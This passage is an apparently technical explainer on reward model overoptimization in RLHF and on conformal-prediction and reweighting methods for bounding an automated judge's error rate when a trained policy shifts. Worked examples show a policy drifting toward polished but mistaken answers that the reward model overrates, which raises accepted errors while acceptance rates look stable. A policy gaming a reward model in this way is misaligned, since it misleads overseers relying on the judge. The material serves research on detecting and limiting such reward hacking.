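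One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The small model scored this answer at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but the answer's gold score was −0.34. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and with 30,000 candidates the gold score was back up to 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimization continued.

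Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes, two of which matter most here. One is noise. If a score is the true quality plus an independent error, an answer with a very high score probably has a positive error. When quality and error both follow bell curves,

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

where V is the variance of each. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores four points above average is only two points better on average. Labels from the old policy can correct this effect, because they would show that the developer should halve every lead. Noise of this kind also can't explain the fall in the gold score, since expected quality in the formula always rises with the score.

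They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of every length in that data. The policy then writes answers so long that people would prefer shorter ones. Labels on the old policy's answers can't reveal this mistake if the old policy never wrote answers that long.

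Protein designers have the same problem when they use a machine-learning model to search for molecules. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, point out that anyone seeking a better property value than those already observed has to search in regions away from the training data, where the model's predictions are least reliable.

### An example with a fixed threshold

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer. The reward model assigns a reward of 0 to weak answers, 2 to sound answers, and 4 to polished answers, which seem expert but contain a mistake. People prefer sound answers to polished ones and polished answers to weak ones, so the reward model's only error is ranking polished answers above sound ones.

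The judge compares two independent answers to the same prompt and accepts a verdict when its confidence is at least 0.8, which requires one answer to outscore the other by about 1.4 points. It therefore accepts a verdict whenever the two answers are of different kinds and escalates the other pairs. It is wrong only when one answer is polished and the other is sound.

Before training, 50% of the answers are weak, 45% are sound and 5% are polished. The judge's confidence is close to its accuracy. On pairs with a two-point lead, its confidence is 88% and its accuracy is 91%. On pairs with a four-point lead, its confidence is 98% and its accuracy is 100%. Its error rate on accepted pairs is 8.3%, the same as in the running example.

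The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one, a standard result that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses. Here r is the answer's reward, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the old policy. The table applies this formula to the example.

| Policy | Weak | Sound | Polished | Acceptance rate | Accepted error rate |
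|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 55% | 8.3% |
| β = 4 | 36% | 54% | 10% | 57% | 19% |
| β = 2 | 24% | 58% | 18% | 57% | 36% |
| β = 1 | 8% | 51% | 42% | 56% | 75% |

The reward model, the threshold and people's preferences are the same in every row. The reward model is right when a two-point lead comes from a sound answer against a weak one, and wrong when it comes from a polished answer against a sound one. The 88% confidence was accurate only for the old mixture of these pairs. At β = 1, weak answers are rare, and the reward model is right on 15% of pairs with a two-point lead.

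A developer watching the acceptance rate and the quality of the answers would see no warning. The acceptance rate barely changes, and the answers improve because most of the weak ones disappear. Only new human labels on accepted pairs would reveal the problem.

### Limiting the damage with the likelihood ratio

If the policy can't move far, the damage is limited. The *likelihood ratio* of an output is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If no ratio exceeds 3, no set of outputs can become more than three times as probable.

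Best-of-n sampling limits the likelihood ratio to at most *n*, because it can return a particular answer only if that answer is among the *n* candidates, and the chance of this is at most *n* times the answer's old probability. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the ratio for a pair of independent answers is the product of the two answers' ratios. People's labels for a given pair don't change, so they cancel out of the ratio. If both answers come from separate rounds of best-of-n sampling, the ratio for the pair is therefore at most *n*².

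In the running example, the judge's 25 accepted errors are 5% of all 500 pairs. At n = 4, this share could rise to at most 4² × 5%, or 80%. At n = 5, the limit is 125%, so it no longer constrains the share. If a developer compares a best-of-n answer with an ordinary one, the limit is n × 5%, which reaches 100% at n = 20.

The n² limit is pessimistic, because only the highest-scoring answer to a prompt has a ratio of *n*. An answer that outscores a fraction *u* of the old policy's answers has a ratio of about n × u^(n−1). At n = 4, the ratio is 4 for the best possible answer and 0.5 for a median one. If the accepted errors were exactly the 5% of pairs with the largest combined ratios, their share would rise to 42% at n = 4 and 53% at n = 5.

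### Limiting the damage with the KL divergence

Reinforcement learning does not cap the likelihood ratio, so researchers usually measure how far the policy has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over answers from the new policy. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. In the RLHF objective, β multiplies this divergence.

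A limit on the KL divergence also limits how common errors can become, through a result called the data-processing inequality. Sorting pairs into two groups, "accepted and wrong" and "everything else", discards information, so it can't make the old and new distributions easier to tell apart. If *p* is the old share of accepted errors, *q* is the new share and *D* is the KL divergence over the pair, then

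q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

With p = 5% and D = 1 nat, *q* can be as high as 56%. When D is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats, *q* can reach 100%. A policy that produces only the pairs the judge gets wrong, in their original proportions, has this divergence. If the two answers in a pair are independent, their KL divergences add up to the pair's, so *q* can reach 100% at about 1.5 nats per answer.

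For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence of one answer as ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table applies all three calculations to the running example's 5%.

| *n* | KL over the pair | Limit from n² | Limit from KL | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 nats | 20% | 33% | 16% |
| 4 | 1.27 nats | 80% | 64% | 42% |
| 8 | 2.41 nats | none | 91% | 78% |
| 16 | 3.67 nats | none | none | 98% |

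These limits assume that training shifts the policy toward exactly the outputs the judge gets wrong. If training only taught the policy to use British spelling, and the judge ignored spelling, the KL divergence could be large while the error share stayed at 5%. Conversely, Gao and colleagues warn that a small but well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

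Optimization against a reward model tends to be well aimed in this sense, because overrated answers have high scores by definition. In the example with polished answers, accepted errors start at 4.5% of all pairs. At β = 2, the KL divergence over the pair is 0.4 nats, and the share rises to 21%, compared with a worst case of 32%. At β = 1, the divergence is 1.6 nats, and the share is 42%, compared with a worst case of 71%. Both shares are more than half of the worst case.

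### When the acceptance rate falls

The limits so far apply to accepted errors as a share of all pairs. The developer's target is for the share of accepted pairs that are errors, which can also rise if the judge accepts fewer correct verdicts.

Suppose the new policy never produces the 275 pairs on which the judge's accepted verdict is right, and produces the other 225 in their old proportions. The judge then escalates 200 of every 225 pairs and is wrong on all 25 it accepts. This shift requires a KL divergence of only ln(500/225), or 0.8 nats over the pair, whereas making every pair an accepted error requires 3.0 nats. A 50% error rate among accepted verdicts requires 0.31 nats.

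If the rates in the running example are the true ones, the smallest shift that can push the accepted error rate past 10% is about 0.001 nats. Accepted errors only have to rise from 5% to 6% of all pairs while correct accepted verdicts fall from 55% to 54%. The shift is this small because the current error rate is already close to the target.

The acceptance rate may well fall in practice. Xu and colleagues found that their reward model was consistently more uncertain on two benchmarks of unfamiliar pairs than on data from its training distribution, so a fixed threshold would escalate more of the unfamiliar pairs to people. This helps if the extra escalated pairs are mainly ones the model would have got wrong, but it raises the error rate among accepted pairs if they are mainly ones it would have got right.

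A useful limit on the accepted error rate therefore also requires a minimum acceptance rate on the new pairs. The developer can check this without human labels by running the judge on the new policy's answers and counting the verdicts that pass the threshold. For a shift of 0.1 nats over the pair, accepted errors can make up at most 17% of all pairs. The accepted error rate is then at most 29% if the judge still accepts 60% of pairs, and at most 58% if it accepts only 30%.

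### Widening the threshold to cover every small shift

A developer can set a stricter threshold at the start instead of working out the damage afterwards. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) extends split conformal prediction so that it keeps its target coverage for every new distribution within a chosen divergence of the old one.

They first show how ordinary conformal prediction can fail. On nine datasets, they built prediction intervals with a nominal coverage of 95%, then gave the test cases weights that grew exponentially along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Even with mild weights, coverage often fell below 95%, sometimes far below. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective has the same exponential form, with the reward in place of the position along that direction.

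Cauchois and colleagues use the calculation from the previous part in reverse. For a maximum shift ρ, let g(b) be the lowest coverage that a set with old coverage *b* could have after the shift. Their method finds the *b* for which g(b) is 90% and sets the conformal cut-off at that higher level. They prove that this level depends only on ρ, the target and the type of divergence, not on the data. The method doesn't require knowing how the inputs changed, and its guarantee even covers changes in how people label.

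For a shift of 0.1 nats over the pair, the old coverage has to be 98.3%. This moves the cut-off from the 451st of the 500 calibration scores to the 492nd, leaving only eight of the judge's most confident errors above it instead of 49. On the counts in the running example, the judge would then accept about 175 pairs instead of 390, and people would judge 650 of every 1,000 pairs like the old ones, up from 220. Because the calibration set is small, the theorem guarantees 89.6% coverage at this cut-off instead of 90%. The paper gives a slightly stricter level that restores the 90% guarantee.

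Larger shifts soon require more labels than a developer can collect. For a shift of 0.5 nats over the pair, the sets can miss the human label on at most 0.026% of old pairs, and certifying that rate takes at least 3,800 calibration pairs. For a shift of 1 nat, the minimum is about 570,000. Even with that many labels, the judge could act alone only on verdicts more confident than its most confident error.

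The guarantee also applies to set coverage, not to the error rate among accepted judgments, so the developer still needs a minimum acceptance rate. Someone also has to choose ρ. Cauchois and colleagues offer a way to estimate a plausible amount of shift from data, but call it heuristic. When the shift comes from optimizing a policy, the developer can compute the KL divergence between the original and optimized policies directly, because both assign a probability to every answer. By the data-processing inequality, the shift in the judge's conformal scores can't exceed the shift in the text, so this value is a safe choice for ρ. It may be much larger than necessary, because it also includes changes in wording that don't affect the judge.

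### How far policies move in practice

The limits in the running example disappear at 1.5 nats per answer. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, best-of-n sampling reached a KL divergence of about 6 nats with 1,000 candidates and 10 nats with 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. In their setting, a penalty only stopped the policy from going further, much as ending training early would have, and didn't make a given KL divergence safer.

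They modeled the gold score as d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β are fitted to each reward model, and β is not the penalty strength. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

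More recent experiments cover similar or greater distances. Ackermann and colleagues plot reinforcement learning runs for text summarization on an axis that extends to a KL divergence of 80 from the starting policy. Some of these runs penalized divergence from a recent policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 candidates, a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

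Values this large are unsurprising, because the KL divergence of an answer adds up over its tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. If each token in a 300-token answer adds 0.01 nats on average, the total is 3 nats, twice the divergence at which the limit disappears.

More preference labels for training the reward model justify moving further, but only slowly. Aouad and colleagues model an aligned policy as choosing among answers with normally distributed quality, using *M* noisy comparisons and a KL budget *K*. They prove that the gain in true quality is at most

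σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in quality and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond roughly ln(pM) nats, further movement adds no quality in this model and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful budget by only 0.7 nats.

They checked the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, small reward models and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew with the square root of ln M, as predicted, although for the smallest reward model a straight line in ln M fitted almost as well. They did not train a policy, so the same budget is less certain to apply to reinforcement learning. The 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise the useful budget by 6.2 nats. A developer who used even a quarter of those extra nats would pass the point where the KL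 limit protects the running example.

### Calibration before and after training

Worst-case limits don't show how much calibration a real reward model loses, and benchmarks may not either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that RLHF applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other models' outputs may be misleading.

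Ackermann and colleagues tracked a reward model's accuracy during training in a toy task, where a policy chose points on a plane and the reward model was a very small neural network. The network ranked pairs from the initial policy accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then declined. More labels from the initial policy wouldn't necessarily help. If no setting of the network fits every region, even unlimited data from one region only produces the best fit there.

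Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration on a policy during training, and say they know of no earlier work that did. Their judge estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. FuturixAI both built the judge and published the study. They adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, then left it unchanged. They used it as the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps, and checked all 25,600 training answers against the answer key. A second judge used the same underlying language model but took its probabilities directly from the model's next-word predictions.

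| Judge | Average gap on the calibration answers | Average gap during training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to output decision probabilities | 4.8 points | 7.4 points |
| Next-word probabilities | 6.2 points | 14.1 points |

The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew for both judges, but optimization may not be the reason. The first column uses the same answers that set the adjustment, which makes the judges look better calibrated than they are, and the second uses answers from a different language model. The first judge's average score stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, with no sign of steady decline. Both judges were underconfident, so a threshold rule would escalate too many correct answers rather than accept too many wrong ones.

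The result was different when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the same model, in a separate run, for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it usually failed. The judge's average probability was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge passed 65% of the correct answers and 9–10% of the incorrect ones, so about two in five of the answers it passed were wrong. With the same pass rates, only about 13% of the passed answers would have been wrong if half of all the answers had been correct. The share of incorrect answers that the judge passed stayed steady during training, so the high error rate came from the choice of problems and not from the policy learning to get incorrect answers past the judge.

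This is encouraging evidence for short training on questions with checkable answers, though it rests on one run for each reward. It doesn't show what happens with human preferences, where a policy can gain reward through tone or length, and no one seems to have published a reward model's accepted error rate on preference pairs before and after training. Calibration errors can also affect the training itself. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), on reward models for software engineering agents, the gap between a score and the true success rate at that score multiplies into the policy update. When the reward model is overconfident about some outputs, training reinforces them too strongly, and the next round of pairs contains more of them.

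## Reweighting old labels to match the new policy

The limits in the previous section depend only on how far the policy has moved. A developer with both policies can also compute the likelihood ratio of each labelled pair, which is how many times as often the new policy would produce that pair as the old policy would. Weighting each old pair by this ratio can make the 500 old labels stand in for labels on the new policy's answers.

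### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied this idea to the conformal cut-off. They give each calibration pair a share of the total weight:

share of pair i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n + w_new)

Here w_i is the likelihood ratio of pair *i*. The new pair also gets a share, with w_new as the numerator. Its score for the true label is not yet known, so the method treats that score as infinite. The cut-off is the lowest score for which the pairs at or below it have shares totaling at least 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this gives the ordinary conformal cut-off.

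The table shows a worked example with five calibration pairs. A 90% target for set coverage needs at least nine pairs even without weights, so the example uses a 60% target.

| Pair | Score of the human label | Weight | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1 | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 2 | 33.3% | 83.3% |
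| New | treated as infinite | 1 | 16.7% | 100% |

Without weights, every row would have a share of one-sixth. The running total would pass 60% at the fourth pair, and the judge would decide alone whenever its confidence was above a cut-off of 0.60. With the weights, the running total passes 60% only at the fifth pair, so the cut-off rises to 0.90. The judge was confident but wrong on the fifth pair, and the new policy produces such pairs twice as often as the old one did.

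To see why this works, suppose someone shuffles the six pairs so that we can't tell which one is new. If the pairs are exchangeable, each has a one-in-six chance of being the new one. But if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to produce a pair, that pair is twice as likely to be the new one as a pair with a ratio of 1. Each pair's share equals its chance of being the new one, so the new pair's score is at or below the cut-off with probability at least 1 − α.

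Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They created the shift by sampling test cases with probabilities that varied exponentially with two of the five input features. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of the unshifted cases and 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighting raised coverage on the shifted cases to 90.8%.

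In the earlier example with weak, sound and polished answers, the accepted errors are the pairs of a polished and a sound answer. These pairs make up 4.5% of the old data and have a likelihood ratio of 4.6 at β = 2, so they make up 21% of the data after reweighting. This equals their share under the new policy, so we can calculate the new error share from the old labels without new human judgments.

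However, the correction lowers the judge's acceptance rate from 55% to about 8%. The judge has 88% confidence in all these mistakes and also in its correct verdicts on sound answers against weak ones, so a single cut-off has to escalate both. The judge then decides alone only when it compares a polished answer with a weak one.

The guarantee is for set coverage, averaged over calibration sets. As before, the error rate among accepted judgments can be as high as 10% divided by the acceptance rate. At an acceptance rate of 8%, this limit is 125%, which is useless. The binomial tests of Jung and colleagues don't apply here either, because a weighted count of errors no longer follows a binomial distribution.

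### Exact weights fail safely

The cut-off now differs from one new pair to the next, because the total includes the new pair's own weight. Suppose the 500 calibration pairs each have a weight of 1 and a new pair has a weight of 60. The new pair makes up 60/560, or 10.7%, of the total, so the running total of the calibration pairs stops at 89.3% and never reaches 90%. The cut-off is then infinite, the prediction set is {A, B}, and the pair goes to a person, however confident the judge is.

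With 500 calibration pairs of weight 1, this happens to any new pair with a weight above 55.6. If the new policy produced only such pairs, people would have to judge all of them. The guarantee would still hold, but the developer would save nothing by using the judge.

Inexact weights don't fail this way. If the developer estimates the weight as 6 instead of 60, the new pair holds only 1.2% of the total, and the judge may decide it alone. Capping large weights at 20 to stabilize the calculation would have a similar effect, because the new pair would hold only 3.8%.

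### Effective sample size

When a few pairs hold most of the weight, the cut-off depends on only a few labels. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this with a common formula for the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The five calibration weights in the table give an effective number of calibration cases of 25/6.5, or about 3.8, compared with 5 if the weights were equal. In the wing-section experiment, coverage varied more from split to split with weights than without. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method with only the effective number of calibration cases, coverage varied almost as much as it had with weights, so the smaller effective sample explained the difference.

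Long text makes this problem severe because the likelihood ratio of an answer is the product of the ratios of its tokens. Suppose training makes each token of an old answer 10% more or 10% less probable, independently and with equal chances. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by 1% with every token. A pair of 300-token answers has 600 tokens, so its average squared weight is 1.01⁶⁰⁰, or about 392. The effective sample size of 500 such pairs is therefore about 500/392, or 1.3.

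| Tokens per answer | KL divergence per answer | Effective sample size of 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 nats | 410 |
| 50 | 0.25 nats | 185 |
| 100 | 0.5 nats | 68 |
| 200 | 1.0 nats | 9 |
| 300 | 1.5 nats | 1.3 |

At 300 tokens, the KL divergence is 1.5 nats per answer, the same value at which the worst-case limits disappeared, so reweighting doesn't work at much larger divergences than those limits do. Even if the calibration weights added up to their expected total of 500, about a third of the new pairs would have a weight above 55.6 and go to people automatically. The formula can also look better on real data than it should, because a sample of 500 pairs will probably miss the rare pairs with the largest weights.

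The developer can avoid the collapse if a single variable drives the whole shift. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if only one variable's distribution changes, and the distribution of inputs at each value of that variable stays the same, the weights need only that variable's likelihood ratio. Best-of-n sampling has this property because its likelihood ratio depends only on how an answer's reward ranks among the old policy's answers to the same prompt, however long the answer is. The effective sample size of 500 pairs is about 96 when both answers come from best-of-4 sampling and about 7 when both come from best-of-16.

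Reinforcement learning would have the same property if it reached the optimum of the RLHF objective, where the ratio depends only on the prompt and the reward. A real training run may also change answers in ways that the reward doesn't explain, and weights based on the reward wouldn't correct for those changes.

Weighting pairs by the judge's confidence alone, a simpler method that uses the same number as the threshold, fails in the example with polished answers. At β = 2, the share of pairs with 88% confidence barely changes, from 49.5% to 48.6%, so the weights would stay close to 1. But the error rate within that group rises from 9% to 42%.

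### When the calibration labels shape the policy

So far, the new policy has not depended on the calibration labels. Protein designers often can't assume this, because laboratory measurements are expensive and they want to use all of them to train their model. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call the resulting situation *feedback covariate shift* and define it in three steps:

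1. Nature or a laboratory supplies labelled cases, drawn independently from one distribution.
2. These cases determine a new distribution of inputs, for example through a model trained on them.
3. A new input comes from that distribution, and its label depends on the input in the same way as before.

A fixed likelihood ratio is no longer enough. When we ask whether calibration pair *i* could have been the new one, we have to imagine that it was absent from the training data and that the new pair was there in its place. This would have led to a slightly different model and a different policy. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore weight pair *i* by

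(probability of pair i under the policy trained on the other pairs plus the new one) / (probability of pair i under the old policy)

The label of the new pair is unknown, so the method repeats the calculation for each possible label. The resulting sets provably have the target coverage, provided the new policy never produces an input that the old policy could not.

With 500 pairs and two possible labels, the developer would need about 1,000 training runs to judge one new pair. Fannjiang and colleagues reduce the work for simple models such as ridge regression, where a formula gives the effect of changing one label, but no such shortcut exists for a language model.

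Their first experiment used two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Other researchers had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations, so every designed protein already had a label. Fannjiang and colleagues trained a model on 96 to 384 proteins, then drew a new protein with a probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness). A larger λ means stronger optimization, like a smaller β in RLHF. Over 2,000 trials per setting, coverage met the 90% target and reached at most 92.4%. With strong optimization and few training proteins, many sets included the whole range of possible brightness, so they gave a designer no information.

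They also tried ordinary weights, which have no guarantee when the training and calibration data are the same. In this experiment, these weights tended to produce intervals that were wider than necessary, which is safer than too narrow. The two methods differed less when the model had more training data, because each protein then had less influence on the model's designs.

The second experiment had 8.6 million labelled variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy, so Fannjiang and colleagues could set aside 10,000 cases for calibration and never use them for training. Once the model is fixed, the policy doesn't depend on the calibration cases, so ordinary weights are valid again. Coverage stayed very close to 90%. At the strongest setting, λ = 7, more than 17% of the designed proteins got an infinite set. In an escalation system, those cases would go to people automatically.

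The developer in the running example has already split the data this way by keeping the 500 calibration pairs out of the reward model's training. Ordinary weights are enough for the first new policy. If the developer later retrains the reward model on other data, the old labels still apply, and only the judge's scores on those pairs need updating.

The feedback returns if the calibration labels influence training, for example if the developer adds them to the next reward model's training data. In their work on policy control, Prinster and colleagues warn that using the prediction sets to choose between policies also invalidates their coverage guarantee. *Show, Don't Ask* (2026) describes a similar problem outside training. Its image-search system asks users to pick from panels of pictures. The panels depend on the user's earlier picks, so a cut-off set before the first question gives too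 little coverage afterwards. The system corrects for this with a likelihood ratio computed from its own selection rule.

### Several rounds of training

Labels often accumulate over several rounds, with each policy producing pairs that help to train the next. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the shuffling argument to this case. They consider every order in which the data could have arrived, and calculate

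share of pair i = (total probability of the orderings in which pair i comes last) / (total probability of all orderings)

If all orderings are equally likely, every pair has a share of 1/(n + 1), as in ordinary conformal prediction. With one fixed new policy, the formula gives the weights of Tibshirani and colleagues. It also covers a long sequence of policies that each depend on all the earlier data. The probability that people give a certain label to a certain pair is the same in every ordering, so it cancels, and the developer needs only the policies' probabilities.

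The theorem holds for any joint distribution that has a density, but summing over 501! orderings is impossible. Prinster and colleagues reduce the number of terms by ignoring the order of the first *n* cases, which doesn't matter because they all came from the same distribution. This leaves on the order of (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t) terms after *t* rounds. With 500 initial pairs, that is 501 terms in the first round, about 127 million in the third and 32 trillion in the fifth.

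They therefore approximate the shares by considering only the last *d* rounds. With *d* = 2, the fifth round needs about 250,000 terms. This approximation loses the exact guarantee, so they tested it on protein design with a small neural network, starting with 32 training cases and 32 calibration cases. With *d* = 3 or 4, coverage stayed at or above the target through all ten rounds, but it fell below the target with ordinary conformal prediction and with the one-round method of Fannjiang and colleagues. Some intervals were infinitely wide, which Prinster and colleagues took as a sign that the policy was optimizing too aggressively.

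They also tested *active learning*, which collects labels for the cases where a model is most uncertain. The approximation with *d* = 3 kept its coverage for 70 rounds. Active learning resembles escalation more closely than protein design does, because an escalation rule also collects labels mainly where the judge is uncertain.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) approximates the shares without discarding the earlier rounds. Its method fills a table with the probability of each case under each round's policy, with a row for each policy and a column for each case. It then rescales the rows and columns repeatedly until each adds up to one. The last row approximates the shares for the newest policy. In a breast cancer diagnosis task, this method led to fewer missed cancers than the shortcut based on recent rounds, and its estimates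 varied less than those from ordinary likelihood ratios.

In an experiment close to the problem of a judge deciding when to abstain, Guo and colleagues had a language model answer questions from SafetyBench, a collection of safety questions, and let it refuse when unsure. They aimed to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10% in at least 80% of 200 repetitions, and report that their method succeeded. The model moved through training checkpoints fixed in advance, so the test covers a changing policy but not the effect of the judgments on later training. Their theorem for this high-probability guarantee is also only asymptotic: it holds as the number of labelled cases grows without limit, and gives no exact guarantee for 500 cases.

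### Do the assumptions hold for human preferences?

All these methods need the probability of each answer under the old and new policies. A developer who has both models can compute it from the token probabilities, using the same sampling settings that produced the answers. If the labelled answers came from several earlier policies, as they did for InstructGPT, the developer has to keep those models too. The prompt probabilities cancel out of the ratio only if the prompts come from the same source as before. If users start to ask different questions, the ratio has to include the prompt probabilities, which no model supplies.

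When some answers come from people or another company's model, the developer has to estimate the ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and used its odds as the weight. The average coverage was 91.0% on inputs with only five features. One of their two classifiers sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which would have made the weight infinite, so they capped it. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that correct coverage requires an exact or very accurate ratio, which is much harder to obtain for long text than for five features.

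The methods also require overlap, meaning that the new policy can produce only what was possible under the old one. Language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, so this holds formally unless the system samples only from the most likely tokens. In practice, 500 pairs can easily contain no examples of a new behavior. Suppose a type of pair had a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the old policy and makes up half of the new policy's output. Its weight is 5,000, more than 90% of the total weight, so people judge every such pair. The guarantee still holds, but the old labels save no work on that half.

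The last assumption is that people would label a pair the same way they did before. Fannjiang and colleagues can rely on this for proteins because a protein's brightness is a physical property. Preference labels depend on the raters. Raters who see many polished answers may learn to spot the mistakes in them, or may get tired and stop checking. New raters and revised instructions can also change the labels. A likelihood ratio can't correct for these changes because it describes only the answers. The experiments above don't test the assumption for preferences, since their labels come from measurements and answer keys.

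A developer can check whether raters still judge the old pairs the same way by asking the current raters to relabel some of them. The two sets of labels won't all match even if nothing has changed. If raters normally agree 72.6% of the time, as Ouyang and colleagues' raters did, the agreement on 100 repeated pairs has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so a fall to 65% could easily be chance. With 500 repeated pairs the standard error is 2 points, but the check then takes as many human judgments as the original calibration set.

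### Covering a family of shifts

A developer who can't compute the ratio may still know which features of the answers are likely to change. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) guarantees coverage for a whole family of shifts by replacing the single cut-off with one that varies with the features of each case, such as its length and reward.

Gibbs and colleagues fit this cut-off by *quantile regression*. For a 90% target, the penalty for a score above the cut-off is 0.9 times its distance from the cut-off, and the penalty for a score below it is 0.1 times that distance. If the cut-off is a single number, minimizing the total penalty puts about 90% of the scores at or below it. Gibbs and colleagues let the cut-off be a weighted sum of *d* chosen functions of the features. They include the new pair in the fit, trying each possible label in turn,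 and put a label in the prediction set if its score is at or below the fitted cut-off.

They prove that the prediction sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time under any shift whose likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of the same functions. If the functions indicate group membership, the guarantee holds within each group, and therefore for any new mixture of the groups.

In the example with polished answers, the developer can sort the pairs into six groups by the rewards of their two answers and set a cut-off for each group. When one answer is polished and the other sound, the judge's confident verdicts are always wrong, so the cut-off is high and every pair goes to people. When one answer is sound and the other weak, the verdicts are always right, so the cut-off is low and the judge decides alone. At β = 2, the judge accepts 36% of the new pairs without error, compared with 8%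 under a single weighted cut-off. The same group cut-offs work at β = 1 or any other mixture, so the developer doesn't have to recalibrate after each round.

Real mistakes don't separate this neatly by reward. If the developer groups pairs by length and the new policy writes a worse kind of long answer, the guarantee no longer applies, because the pairs inside the group have changed. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) applies the approach to language model outputs and interprets its guarantee the same way, as protection against shifts in the inputs but not in how people label them.

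Adding more functions widens the family but makes the cut-off less precise. For groups, Gibbs and colleagues show that coverage can exceed the target by up to

number of groups / ((n + 1) × share of cases in the group)

With five groups and 500 pairs, this is 5 percentage points for a group containing a fifth of the cases, so some cases are escalated unnecessarily. If there are more functions than labelled pairs, the regression can fit every score exactly, and the sets include every label. Gibbs and colleagues can still use very flexible families of functions by penalizing complicated cut-offs, but they then estimate the coverage under each shift instead of guaranteeing 90%.

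Small groups remain the main obstacle. Only six of the 500 labelled pairs contain long bulleted lists, and a group needs at least nine labelled pairs to have its own 90% cut-off. People would therefore have to judge every pair in that group until the developer had collected more labels for it.

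## Guarantees that assume nothing about the inputs

Reweighting works only if the developer knows how the new policy's answers differ from the old ones. Other methods keep their guarantees even if an adversary chooses every input, so they cover a policy that searches for the reward model's mistakes. Most of these methods instead assume that a fairly simple rule explains people's judgments. Some may send every pair to people.

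### Knowing what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a strict standard for a learner that may decline to answer. An adversary picks the true rule from a known collection and presents one case at a time. The learner either answers or replies "don't know", and it sees the correct label only when it replies "don't know". All its answers must be accurate, though the whole run may fail with a small probability δ. The number of "don't know" replies must stay below a fixed limit, whatever cases the adversary presents. Li and colleagues wanted a standard for reinforcement learning, where the learner's own behaviour affects which cases it sees next.

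Suppose people always prefer the more accurate answer, but the judge starts with four possible rules for what they prefer. They might prefer the more accurate answer, the shorter one, the politer one or the one with more sources. The judge decides a pair alone only if all the rules still possible give the same verdict.

| Pair | Accuracy | Brevity | Politeness | Sources | What happens | Rules left |
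|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | B | Judge escalates, person picks A | Accuracy, brevity |
| 2 | B | B | A | B | Judge picks B alone | Accuracy, brevity |
| 3 | B | A | A | B | Judge escalates, person picks B | Accuracy |

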